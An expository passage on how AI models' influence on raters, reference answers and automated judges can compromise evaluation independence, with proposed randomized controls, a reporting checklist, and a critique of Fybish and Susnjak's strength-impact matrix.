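To measure the effect on raters, a developer could randomly assign them to use chatbot A or chatbot B for a month, then have everyone compare the same answers from both without knowing which chatbot wrote which. Suppose A wins 58% of comparisons among its own users and 52% among B's users. The 6-point gap comes from the month of use. If every comparison came from a different rater, detecting that gap would take about 1,100 raters in each group. The trial can't remove the influence of chatbot prose that raters read in earlier years, even if they stopped using chatbots for a few weeks first.

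The developer can run a similar test on reference answers by randomly giving half of the writers access to a chatbot and scoring the same model against both sets of answers. For automated judges, the developer can use a control from Pan and colleagues' essay experiment and have the judge grade each answer again without seeing earlier rounds of revision.

Developers can also keep their old models and old tests. In this made-up example, they score two models against reference answers from two years:

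| Model | 2023 reference answers | 2026 reference answers |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 model | 70% | 78% |
| 2026 model | 74% | 82% |

A company that compared each model with the reference answers from its own year would report an improvement from 70% to 82%. But the 2023 model gained 8 points without changing, so only 4 of the 12 points come from the new model. The table doesn't show why the reference answers changed. People might have moved towards the model's style because they read its output, or for unrelated reasons. Finding out would require random assignment or a comparison like the one Yakura and colleagues made for "delve".

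### What a report of results should state

Readers can't judge how independent a test is unless the developer describes where the correct answers came from. A report of results should state:

- when people wrote the labels or reference answers, and how long the model or its predecessors had been in use by then;
- who these people were and how the developer recruited them;
- which models they used, how often, and whether they saw any model's answer before giving their own;
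- whether a model drafted, edited or selected any of the answers;
- which version of an automated judge gave the scores, and whose ratings it learned from;
- for predictions about people, who saw the output, what they did about it, and how often the prediction came true where nobody saw it.

For example, a company might report that 60 teachers graded 2,000 corrected essays in March 2026 without knowing which system had corrected them. It might add that 41 of the teachers used a chatbot every week, and that 18 of those used an earlier version of the model. Readers could then compare the grades each group gave. A difference wouldn't prove that using a chatbot had influenced the teachers' grading, since teachers who choose a chatbot may already have liked its style, but it would show where an experiment is worth running.

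A new test isn't necessarily independent of the model it evaluates. *Can an AI Evaluate a Mind It Has Already Helped Change?* points out that a doctor's later diagnosis doesn't independently confirm a model's classification if the doctor had already seen that classification. A new questionnaire has the same problem if the patient has spent weeks discussing their feelings with the model.

### A matrix for deciding how much to worry

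Few developers can afford a randomized trial for every use of a model. Fybish and Susnjak propose a matrix to help them decide where influence matters most. *Strength* is how much a model changes the data that it later learns from or faces in tests. *Impact* is how serious the consequences of that influence are. They give one example for each combination:

| Strength | Low impact | Medium impact | High impact |
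|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Earthquake aftershocks | Retail stock forecasts | One-time market exploit |
| Medium | Personal music recommendations | Online shop recommendations | Bail risk scores |
| High | Computer game characters | Surge pricing | Credit scoring |

When strength is low and impact is low or medium, they advise developers to watch for outside changes in the data. When impact is low but strength is medium or high, developers can use automatic retraining or optimization. Whenever impact is high, people should govern the system and redesign it if necessary, and developers should avoid automatic retraining.

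Putting impact first is sensible, because a developer can often tell that a mistake would be serious long before anyone has measured the model's influence. But the three rules don't cover online shop recommendations or surge pricing, which combine medium impact with medium or high strength. Fybish and Susnjak suggest only specific algorithms for these cases.

Some of the paper's placements also conflict with its definitions. It rates inventory forecasts as medium impact because bad forecasts lead to spoiled goods and lost sales, but it defines impact as the consequences of the model's influence, which it considers negligible here. It rates the market exploit as low strength because the developer uses the prediction only once, even though the exploit permanently changes how the market works.

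The answer also depends on what the model predicts. Fybish and Susnjak say that a hurricane forecast has negligible performative impact because it doesn't change the storm's path. That is right for a model that predicts the path, but a model that predicts deaths could have a large effect if people evacuate in response. They acknowledge that their placements are subjective and depend on how people use the model.

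None of the nine examples is a language model, and a general chatbot wouldn't fit in a single cell. Its answers to arithmetic problems don't affect what is correct, its claims about software occasionally do, and its advice to someone in a crisis could change that person's life. A developer would have to place each use separately, and could start by running randomized tests on the uses where the impact would be high and the strength of the effect is unknown.
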